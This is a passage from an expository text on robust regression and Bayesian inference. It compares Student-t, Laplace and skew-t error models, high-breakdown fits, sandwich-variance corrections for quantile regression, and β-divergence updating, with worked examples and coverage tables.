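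In the example, the central group is x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the sixth point, at x = 20, gets a weight of 0.07. Turning the line around x = 2 now reduces the weighted distance to the sixth point by 18 × 0.07, or about 1.3, but adds 3.9 to the weighted distance from the good points, so the line stays at y = x. Moving the sixth point further out does not change this, because its weight falls in proportion to its distance and the reduction never exceeds about 1.3.

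These weights depend only on the predictors, so they also downweight good leverage points. If the sixth observation were a correct reading at (20, 20), it would reduce the standard error of the least-squares slope by a factor of more than five. In Giloni and colleagues' simulations with normal errors and no outliers, weighted least absolute deviations had the largest variance of the methods they reported. But it did much better than the unweighted version when the outliers were at leverage points.

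Peña Gil and colleagues propose a Bayesian version in which the error variance differs between observations. Desgagné and Gagnon describe it as giving an observation less weight the farther it lies from most of the data, which limits how far outliers can move the posterior from the one based on the good observations alone.

The same idea works with Student-t losses. He, Simpson and Wang (2000), in *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, apply a t-type likelihood to suitably weighted residuals and obtain a breakdown point that does not shrink as the number of predictors grows and reaches one half with the Cauchy score. The weights are essential to this result. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses*, introduce a family of losses that runs from the Cauchy to the squared loss, all redescending except the squared loss. They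 point out that even with a redescending loss, the influence of a leverage point is unbounded without weights or restrictions on the predictors.

### Starting from a high-breakdown fit

Another remedy starts by fitting the majority of the data. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. For a straight line, this means finding the narrowest strip that covers half of the observations. In the example, a strip of zero width along y = x covers five of the six points, wherever the sixth lies.

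Such fits are imprecise when the errors are normal, so Yohai's 1987 MM-estimator starts from one and then improves the precision with an M-estimation step.

A Student-t fit can use the same kind of start. With the sixth point at (1000, 0), the t likelihood still has a local peak at a slope of 0.996, and a search that starts from y = x stops there. But the nearly flat line has a likelihood about 24 times as high, so the sensible answer is no longer the maximum likelihood estimate. Mizera and Müller recommend the highest peak because, with fixed predictors, a single outlying response can pull a local peak off to infinity. That choice can be wrong when a predictor is an outlier, as it is here.

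A good starting estimate does not remove every effect of leverage. In Giloni and colleagues' simulations, the MM-estimator was nearly as precise as least squares on clean data, but it was more biased than weighted least absolute deviations when outliers three standard deviations from the line were also leverage points. Xuming He proves in *A local breakdown property of robust tests in linear regression* that all estimates based on residuals alone have a breakdown slope of zero, the worst value of this measure of local stability, even if their breakdown point is one half.

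### Modelling the predictors

The analyst can also give the predictors a distribution. If the pairs (x, y) independently follow a bivariate t distribution, each pair's weight depends on its distance from the centre of the data, so an extreme x lowers the weight even if the point lies close to the line. As with predictor-based weights, a correct reading far from the others also loses much of its influence.

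If the main concern is misrecorded predictors, a more direct model treats the recorded x as the true value plus an error. That error needs heavy tails too, since a normal distribution would make an error as large as a misplaced decimal point practically impossible. The model also needs a distribution for the true predictor values, and the data must be informative enough to separate errors in x from errors in y. The model is worth the effort when the analyst knows something about how the predictors were measured.

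### Different centres for skewed errors

With symmetric errors, the mean, the median and the location estimates from all three replacement models aim at the same centre. With skewed errors, each aims at the value of μ that solves

E[ψ((y − μ)/σ)] = 0,

and this value depends on ψ. A model that discounts distant observations gives less weight to the long tail, so its centre moves towards the side where most of the data lie.

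Lucas illustrates this in *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator* with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, shifted to have mean zero. Its density jumps to a peak at −2 and then decays exponentially to the right. Lucas's large-sample values for the t fits turn out to assume a scale of 1, so the table also gives values from solving for μ and σ together. The last column gives averages over Lucas's simulated samples, with the scale estimated separately in each t fit.

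| Estimate | Large-sample value, σ = 1 | Large-sample value, σ fitted | Average in samples of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | −0.506 | −0.39 | −0.370 |
| Median | −0.614 | −0.614 | −0.545 |
| Student-t, ν = 1 | −0.773 | −0.82 | −0.711 |

More data would not make these estimates agree. Lucas does not count the differences against the robust estimators, because they estimate different quantities and the analyst has to decide which one is of interest. Suppose repair costs follow the unshifted distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.39. Someone budgeting for 1,000 repairs needs the mean, because the total will be about 2,000, but the median may be more useful for finding out what a typical customer pays. The t centres are harder to justify as targets, since they depend on ν and on the scale.

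In regression, skewed errors do less harm to slopes than to intercepts. If the errors have the same skewed distribution at every predictor value, changing the centre being estimated, for example from the mean to the median, moves the line up or down by a constant. The slopes change only if the error distribution changes with the predictors. For example, if y = x + xe for positive x, and e follows Lucas's distribution, the true slope is 1 for the mean of y and 0.39 for the median.

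In Arashi's simulations with skewed, heavy-tailed errors (ν = 4), a symmetric t model had a coefficient error of 1.37, against 2.40 for the normal model. When the errors were skewed but light-tailed, the t model did slightly worse than the normal model, at 1.14 against 1.07. The t model's advantage therefore came from how it handles heavy tails, not from any protection against skewness.

### Skewed versions of the three models

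The skew-t distribution adds a parameter α to the t. Azzalini and Genton use the density

f(z) = 2t(z; ν) × T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1), where z = (y − ξ)/ω.

Here t is the ordinary Student-t density, T is its cumulative distribution function, and ξ and ω are the location and scale. A positive α moves probability from the left side to the right, α = 0 gives the symmetric t, and infinite ν gives the skew-normal. The skew-normal likelihood is flat in α at α = 0 for every sample once the other parameters have been optimised. Azzalini and Genton found no such problem with the skew-t at finite ν.

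Estimating α takes a fair amount of data. In simulations with α = 2 and ν = 5, the interquartile range of the estimates was 1.4 with 100 observations and 0.6 with 400. The estimate is infinite if every observation lies on the same side of a known ξ, which happens in about 20% of samples of 25 when α = 5.

The location ξ is generally neither the mean nor the median, so the analyst must calculate the quantity of interest from the fitted distribution. Azzalini and Genton did this for the chemical-plant data, where their estimate of ν was 1.14. Varying ν within one standard error took the mean of the fitted errors from 0.457 to infinity, but the median only from 0.245 to 0.301. They centred their predictions on the median. The estimated α was 0.28 with a standard error of 0.65, so there was no real evidence of skewness in these data.

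Arashi builds a different skew-t by adding a positive random shift, proportional to a parameter δ, to each normal error before applying the random precision. With 200 observations and δ set to 1, 2 or 3, the average estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, though each average came from only six data sets.

The location of the asymmetric Laplace distribution is both its peak and its τ-quantile, so an analyst who estimates τ instead of fixing it lets the data choose which quantile to report. For Lucas's distribution, the best-fitting τ approaches zero and the location approaches −2, the lower edge of the data. This is a good description of the errors and a poor summary of their centre. The mean of the fitted distribution,

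μ + b(1 − 2τ)/(τ(1 − τ)),

is still correct, because the exponential distribution is the limiting case of the asymmetric Laplace.

The mixture whose second component is centred at μ + δ is already skewed, and its mean is μ + εδ. Suppose 90% of readings are standard normal and 10% come from a normal distribution of the same width centred at 5. The main component is centred at 0, while the median of all readings is 0.14 and the mean is 0.5. If the second group consists of faulty readings, the analyst wants 0. If it consists of real but unusual cases, such as expensive repairs, the mean of 0.5 may be the right answer. The likelihood is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to choose based on how the data arose.

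## Whether to change the error model or the estimating procedure

An analyst worried about bad readings can change the assumed error distribution or the estimating procedure. The statistician George Box preferred the first and John Tukey the second. Huber recounts that Box thought nobody should tamper with the data and that the model itself should be robust. Box had coined the term, and when the two argued about this at a meeting, he reminded Tukey of that and said he could define it however he wanted. Tukey saw robustness as a property of the procedure, which usually achieves it by weighting or trimming the observations.

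Huber suspects that neither approach comes first, since a robust procedure can lead to a least favourable model and such a model can lead to a robust procedure. When estimating a single centre, the two approaches often give the same number, as with the Huber loss or a t fit with fixed ν. The choice matters more for intervals, forecasts and data more complicated than a list of readings.

### What a likelihood adds

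A full model gives a distribution for the next observation, and an analyst can compare its likelihood with that of a rival model, for example to see whether a t or a normal distribution fits the same residuals better. The minimum values of the Huber loss and Tukey's biweight cannot be compared this way, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes its minimum value but not the estimate.

A likelihood also extends easily to incomplete data. Yang, Wang and He (2016), in *Posterior Inference in Bayesian Quantile Regression with Asymmetric Laplace Likelihood*, analyse the working hours of 753 women, 325 of whom did no paid work. They treat these women's zero hours as censored values of an underlying variable that can be negative. The loss then has many local minima, so it is hard to minimise, but a sampling algorithm can still explore the posterior. Ji, Lee and Rabe-Hesketh (2024), in *Valid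 standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data*, add examples that also use the Laplace likelihood, with random effects for groups of observations and with repeated measurements modelled jointly with the time to an event.

### Relying on the tail

The main argument against trusting a model is that its conclusions can depend on the tails, where there are few data. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2023) compares a t distribution with ν = 5 and a normal with the same median and quartiles. The probability of any event differs by at most 0.043 between the two, and their densities look almost identical on a graph. But the t distribution puts 0.41% of errors more than five scale units from the centre, about 1,200 times as many as the normal.

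We can reasonably expect an expert to state a median and quartiles, but not a probability that small. A sample of 50 would usually contain no such error under either distribution. But the log-likelihood is a sum of log densities, which differ more and more towards the tails, so a few distant readings can make the two models give very different results.

This is a good argument against taking any tail literally, but it isn't a reason to prefer normal errors, which also involve a very strong assumption about the tail. A t model with a small ν is less sensitive to wrong assumptions about distant readings because it gives them little influence.

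### Intervals from a wrong likelihood

A wrong model can give a good estimate with a misleading interval, and the Laplace model is an example. Each reading adds +1/b or −1/b to the slope of the log likelihood, so the slope has variance n/b² at the true centre. Raising μ by a small amount δ moves about nf(0)δ readings from above μ to below it, where f is the true error density. This lowers the slope by 2nf(0)δ/b, so the curvature is 2nf(0)/b.

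The error of the estimate is roughly the slope at the true centre divided by the curvature, so its variance is

(n/b²) / (2nf(0)/b)² = 1/(4f(0)²n).

This is the median's usual variance, and b has cancelled. An analyst is likely to take one of two other variances from the model. In a large sample, the posterior variance is one over the curvature, or b/(2f(0)n). The textbook information formula, which assumes that the errors are Laplace, gives b²/n.

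If the errors are Laplace, f(0) is 1/(2b) and all three variances are equal. If they are normal with standard deviation σ, b converges to 0.798σ and f(0) is 0.399/σ. The true variance is then 1.57σ²/n, the posterior variance σ²/n and the textbook variance 0.64σ²/n. Nominal 95% intervals therefore cover the true centre only about 88% of the time if they come from the Laplace posterior, and 79% if they use the textbook variance.

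The posterior variance divided by the true variance is 2bf(0), where b is the mean absolute error. The table applies this formula to other error distributions, including a contaminated normal with ε = 0.1 and k = 3.

| True errors | Posterior variance relative to true variance | Coverage, posterior | Coverage, textbook formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 88% | 79% |
| Contaminated normal | 0.71 | 90% | 84% |
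| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.81 | 92% | 89% |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 1.00 | 95% | 95% |
| Laplace | 1.00 | 95% | 95% |

The coverage at ν = 2 is correct only by coincidence. Student-t errors are less sharply peaked there than Laplace errors, but their heavier tails raise b just enough to compensate.

With normal errors, the t model with ν = 4 does better. Its 95% intervals cover the true value about 94% of the time with the posterior variance and 93% with the textbook variance of 0.97σ²/n. With Cauchy errors, the same model's posterior variance is 1.6 times the estimate's true variance, so its 95% intervals are too wide and cover about 99% of the time.

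### The sandwich variance

The same calculation works for any smooth enough likelihood. Let J be the variance of one observation's contribution to the slope, and H its average contribution to the curvature. The true variance of the estimate is J/(nH²), as in Huber's theorem, while the posterior variance is 1/(nH). With several parameters, J and H are matrices and the true variance is

H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n.

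Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because J lies between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals H and the formula reduces to the usual one. Gagnon and Hayashi derived their efficiency results for the t model from a variance of this form.

For quantile regression, H depends on the density of the errors at the fitted quantile, which is hard to estimate. Yang and colleagues avoid estimating it separately because the posterior variance already contains it. For a single median, if V is the posterior variance, their correction amounts to

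V² / (b²/n),

the square of the posterior variance divided by the textbook variance. With normal errors this is 1/0.64 = 1.57 in units of σ²/n, as it should be. Doubling b doubles V and leaves the ratio unchanged, so in large samples the result doesn't depend on the scale that the analyst chose.

They tested the correction on 1,000 simulated data sets for each setting. The table gives the range of coverage across the three coefficients for nominal 90% intervals from median regressions with 500 observations. The rank-based intervals come from a standard non-Bayesian method.

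| Simulated data | Uncorrected | Corrected | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t errors, ν = 3 | 86–89% | 90–93% | 89–90% |
| Normal errors, spread depends on a predictor | 75–88% | 90–93% | 90–91% |
| One slope varies between quantiles | 72–84% | 90–92% | 89–91% |

The formula for the Laplace model predicts 86% in the first row. The other rows are worse because the Laplace model also assumes that the errors have the same spread everywhere. The uncorrected intervals fail most for the predictor that affects the spread, and a t or normal model with a constant scale can fail in the same way.

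With complete data, the rank-based method was about as good as the correction, so this experiment gives little reason to use a Laplace posterior. The case for using one is stronger with censored data. In simulations with about 30% of responses censored, coverage was 58–86% without the correction, 86–91% with it and 83–90% for the bootstrap. In the data on working hours, setting the Laplace scale to 1 produced very narrow intervals, which Yang and colleagues say "cannot be taken seriously".

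#### Other corrections

Sriram (2015), in *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, runs the analysis twice. The first run gives an estimate and a sandwich variance. The second replaces the Laplace likelihood with a normal likelihood that is centred on that estimate and has that variance.

A simpler approach is to multiply the log likelihood by a constant. For a single median with normal errors, a factor of 0.64 raises the posterior variance from σ²/n to the correct 1.57σ²/n. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) tunes such a factor until the intervals reach their nominal coverage. But one factor changes every coefficient's variance in the same proportion. In the second row of the table, uncorrected coverage was 75% for one slope and 88% for the other, so no single factor could correct both.

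Ji and colleagues prefer the infinitesimal jackknife. It measures each observation's influence by the posterior covariance between a parameter and that observation's log likelihood, which shows how far the posterior mean would move if the observation counted slightly more. The variation of these influences across observations gives the standard error. The method needs only one run of the sampling algorithm and works for other likelihoods, including Student-t. For clustered data, such as pupils in the same classroom, the influences within each cluster are added up first.

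In their simulations with 200 observations and a fixed Laplace scale, the uncorrected standard errors were up to 300% too large, depending on the scale. Standard errors with Yang and colleagues' correction could still be more than 50% too large, especially at the 10% and 90% quantiles, although the correction did well when the scale came from a median fit. The jackknife standard errors were close to correct throughout, but the jackknife intervals still contained the true value too rarely at those two quantiles when the scale was large, because the posterior mean was biased.

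Many users apply none of these corrections. Ji and colleagues point out that the popular R package brms and Stata's Bayesian quantile regression command report uncorrected intervals. On a classic data set of food spending in 235 households, both gave considerably smaller standard errors than most other methods.

A sandwich variance corrects an interval's width but not its centre. If a t model with ν = 5 is fitted to Lucas's skewed errors, the interval shrinks around −0.39 as the sample grows and eventually excludes the mean of zero, however well its width is estimated. An interval can also have the right centre but the wrong width. *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2026) corrects the centre by replacing the intercept in each posterior draw with a quantile of the residuals, calculated from a screened set of observations. It also proves that coverage can fall to zero in large samples unless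 the width is adjusted as well.

### Keeping the normal model and changing the update

A third option is to change how the data update the model. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, object that a heavy-tailed model must both describe what the analyst believes about the data and protect the fit from outliers. They would rather the analyst state the best available model, however simple, and make the fitting robust separately.

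The method replaces the log likelihood in Bayes' rule with another loss:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × Σ loss(yᵢ)).

Setting w = 1 and the loss to −log f(y) gives ordinary Bayesian updating. That loss grows without limit as f(y) approaches zero, which is why a distant reading can dominate a normal fit. A common alternative comes from the β-divergence, also called the density power divergence:

loss(y) = −f(y)^α/α + (1/(1 + α)) ∫ f(u)^(1+α) du.

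The 2023 paper writes β for 1 + α. As α approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary updating. For a normal model with known σ, the integral does not depend on μ, and differentiating the other term gives a pull proportional to

z exp(−αz²/2).

Each reading's weight is therefore proportional to its model density raised to the power α. With α = 0.22, the pull is 1.12 at three scale units, 0.32 at five and 0.0002 at ten. Under a t model with ν = 4, it is 1.15, 0.86 and 0.48. With the density weights, the 15.0 in the six introductory readings would have practically no influence.

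The method loses little efficiency under normal errors. Its variance is (1 + α)³/(1 + 2α)^(3/2) times that of the mean, which is 1.05 for α = 0.22, compared with 1.12 for the t model. It combines a normal model with the behaviour of a redescending M-estimator such as Tukey's biweight. It also has a similar drawback, because the loss is bounded when σ is known, so a flat prior on μ gives an improper posterior.

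#### Experiments

In 2018, Jewson and colleagues fitted a normal model to 1,000 simulated readings, 99% from a standard normal distribution and 1% from a normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. Ordinary Bayesian updating widened the fit to accommodate the 1%; in a large sample, the fitted standard deviation would be about 1.22. Updating with the β-divergence instead, with α = 0.5, fitted the other 99% well.

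The later paper includes a direct comparison with t errors, using 1,000 readings, 90% from a standard normal and 10% from a normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. Under ordinary updating, the normal model and the t model with ν = 5 gave clearly different predictions. With α = 0.22, their predictions were similar, and both models described the main group of readings better than either had under ordinary updating.

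That is a hard test for the t model, because all the contamination is on one side and much of it is only a few units away. A smaller ν would have made the model more resistant to this contamination. The paper also compares predictions from the same two models in data on 192 cancer patients. The β-divergence again brought the predictions closer together, which is reassuring but does not show that either model is right.

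Jewson and colleagues also prove a general result about this stability. If two models never disagree about any probability by more than ε, the difference in how closely their predictions match the data is at most proportional to ε, apart from terms that vanish in large samples. The bound becomes useless as α approaches zero. It also cannot be compared directly with the corresponding result for ordinary updating, because the paper measures closeness by the β-divergence.

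### Choosing the loss and its weight

The new methods require choosing α and w instead of a tail. A larger α gives more protection but less precision, and as α grows without limit, the data no longer affect the posterior. There are several published rules for setting α from the data, for example by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error. In the comparison with t errors, the results were nearly the same for all α of 0.2 or more.

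The choice is harder when each observation consists of many measurements, because even ordinary observations then have low densities. With α = 0.5 and normal errors, the method is 84% efficient for a single measurement but only 27% for observations of 20 independent measurements. Other divergences, such as the Hellinger divergence, avoid this problem but require a separate estimate of the data's density, which is difficult in many dimensions. In the 2018 experiment, the Hellinger version made the normal distribution too narrow.

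The weight w determines the width of the posterior. The 2018 paper sets it to 1 and argues that this is not arbitrary, because both the model and the divergence have a standard form. For the β-divergence, that argument fails because a density has units. Suppose α = 0.22 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of one centimetre. With the data in centimetres, the posterior variance is 1.65σ²/n and a 95% interval covers about 99% of the time. With the same data in metres, the variance is 0.60σ²/n and the coverage is about 86%, although the estimate is the same. An analyst who wants reliable intervals therefore has to calibrate w or use a sandwich variance, just as with the Laplace likelihood.

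### Predicting the next reading

A t model and a robustly fitted normal model can give similar estimates of the centre but very different predictions. Under the t model, past outliers are evidence that more will occur, whereas the robust fit gives them little weight and predicts from a normal distribution in which they hardly ever occur.

Suppose 90% of errors come from a standard normal distribution and 10% from a normal distribution three times as wide. The table shows the share of large errors that each model predicts after it is fitted to a very large sample.

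| Fitted model | Beyond 3 units | Beyond 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, ordinary fit | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| Normal, β-divergence fit with α = 0.22 | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| Laplace | 4.4% | 0.54% |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 3.5% | 0.63% |
| Contaminated normal (true model) | 3.4% | 0.96% |

The robust normal fit is adequate for everyday predictions, since its 95% interval for the next reading covers about 93%. But it underestimates the frequency of errors beyond five units by a factor of about 1,000, which is worse than the ordinary normal fit. The t model is close to correct on both measures, but its power-law tail predicts too many errors farther out. It puts about one reading in 10,000 beyond 15 units, where the true share is one in 17 million.

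*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) treats it as a fault of the t model that 1% of the observations can substantially inflate the predicted variance. Whether it is a fault depends on what the forecast is for. If the outliers are transmission errors from a thermometer, they carry no information about tomorrow's temperature, so a forecast of the temperature should leave them out, though a forecast of what the thermometer will report should include them. If the outliers are real floods or losses, leaving them out could be very expensive. Jewson and colleagues make a similar distinction between setting betting odds, where a badly wrong tail probability can be ruinous, and choosing a treatment that works for most patients.

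If the wide component of a contaminated normal represents faults, the narrow component predicts a fault-free reading, and the full mixture predicts whatever the instrument will report, faulty or not.
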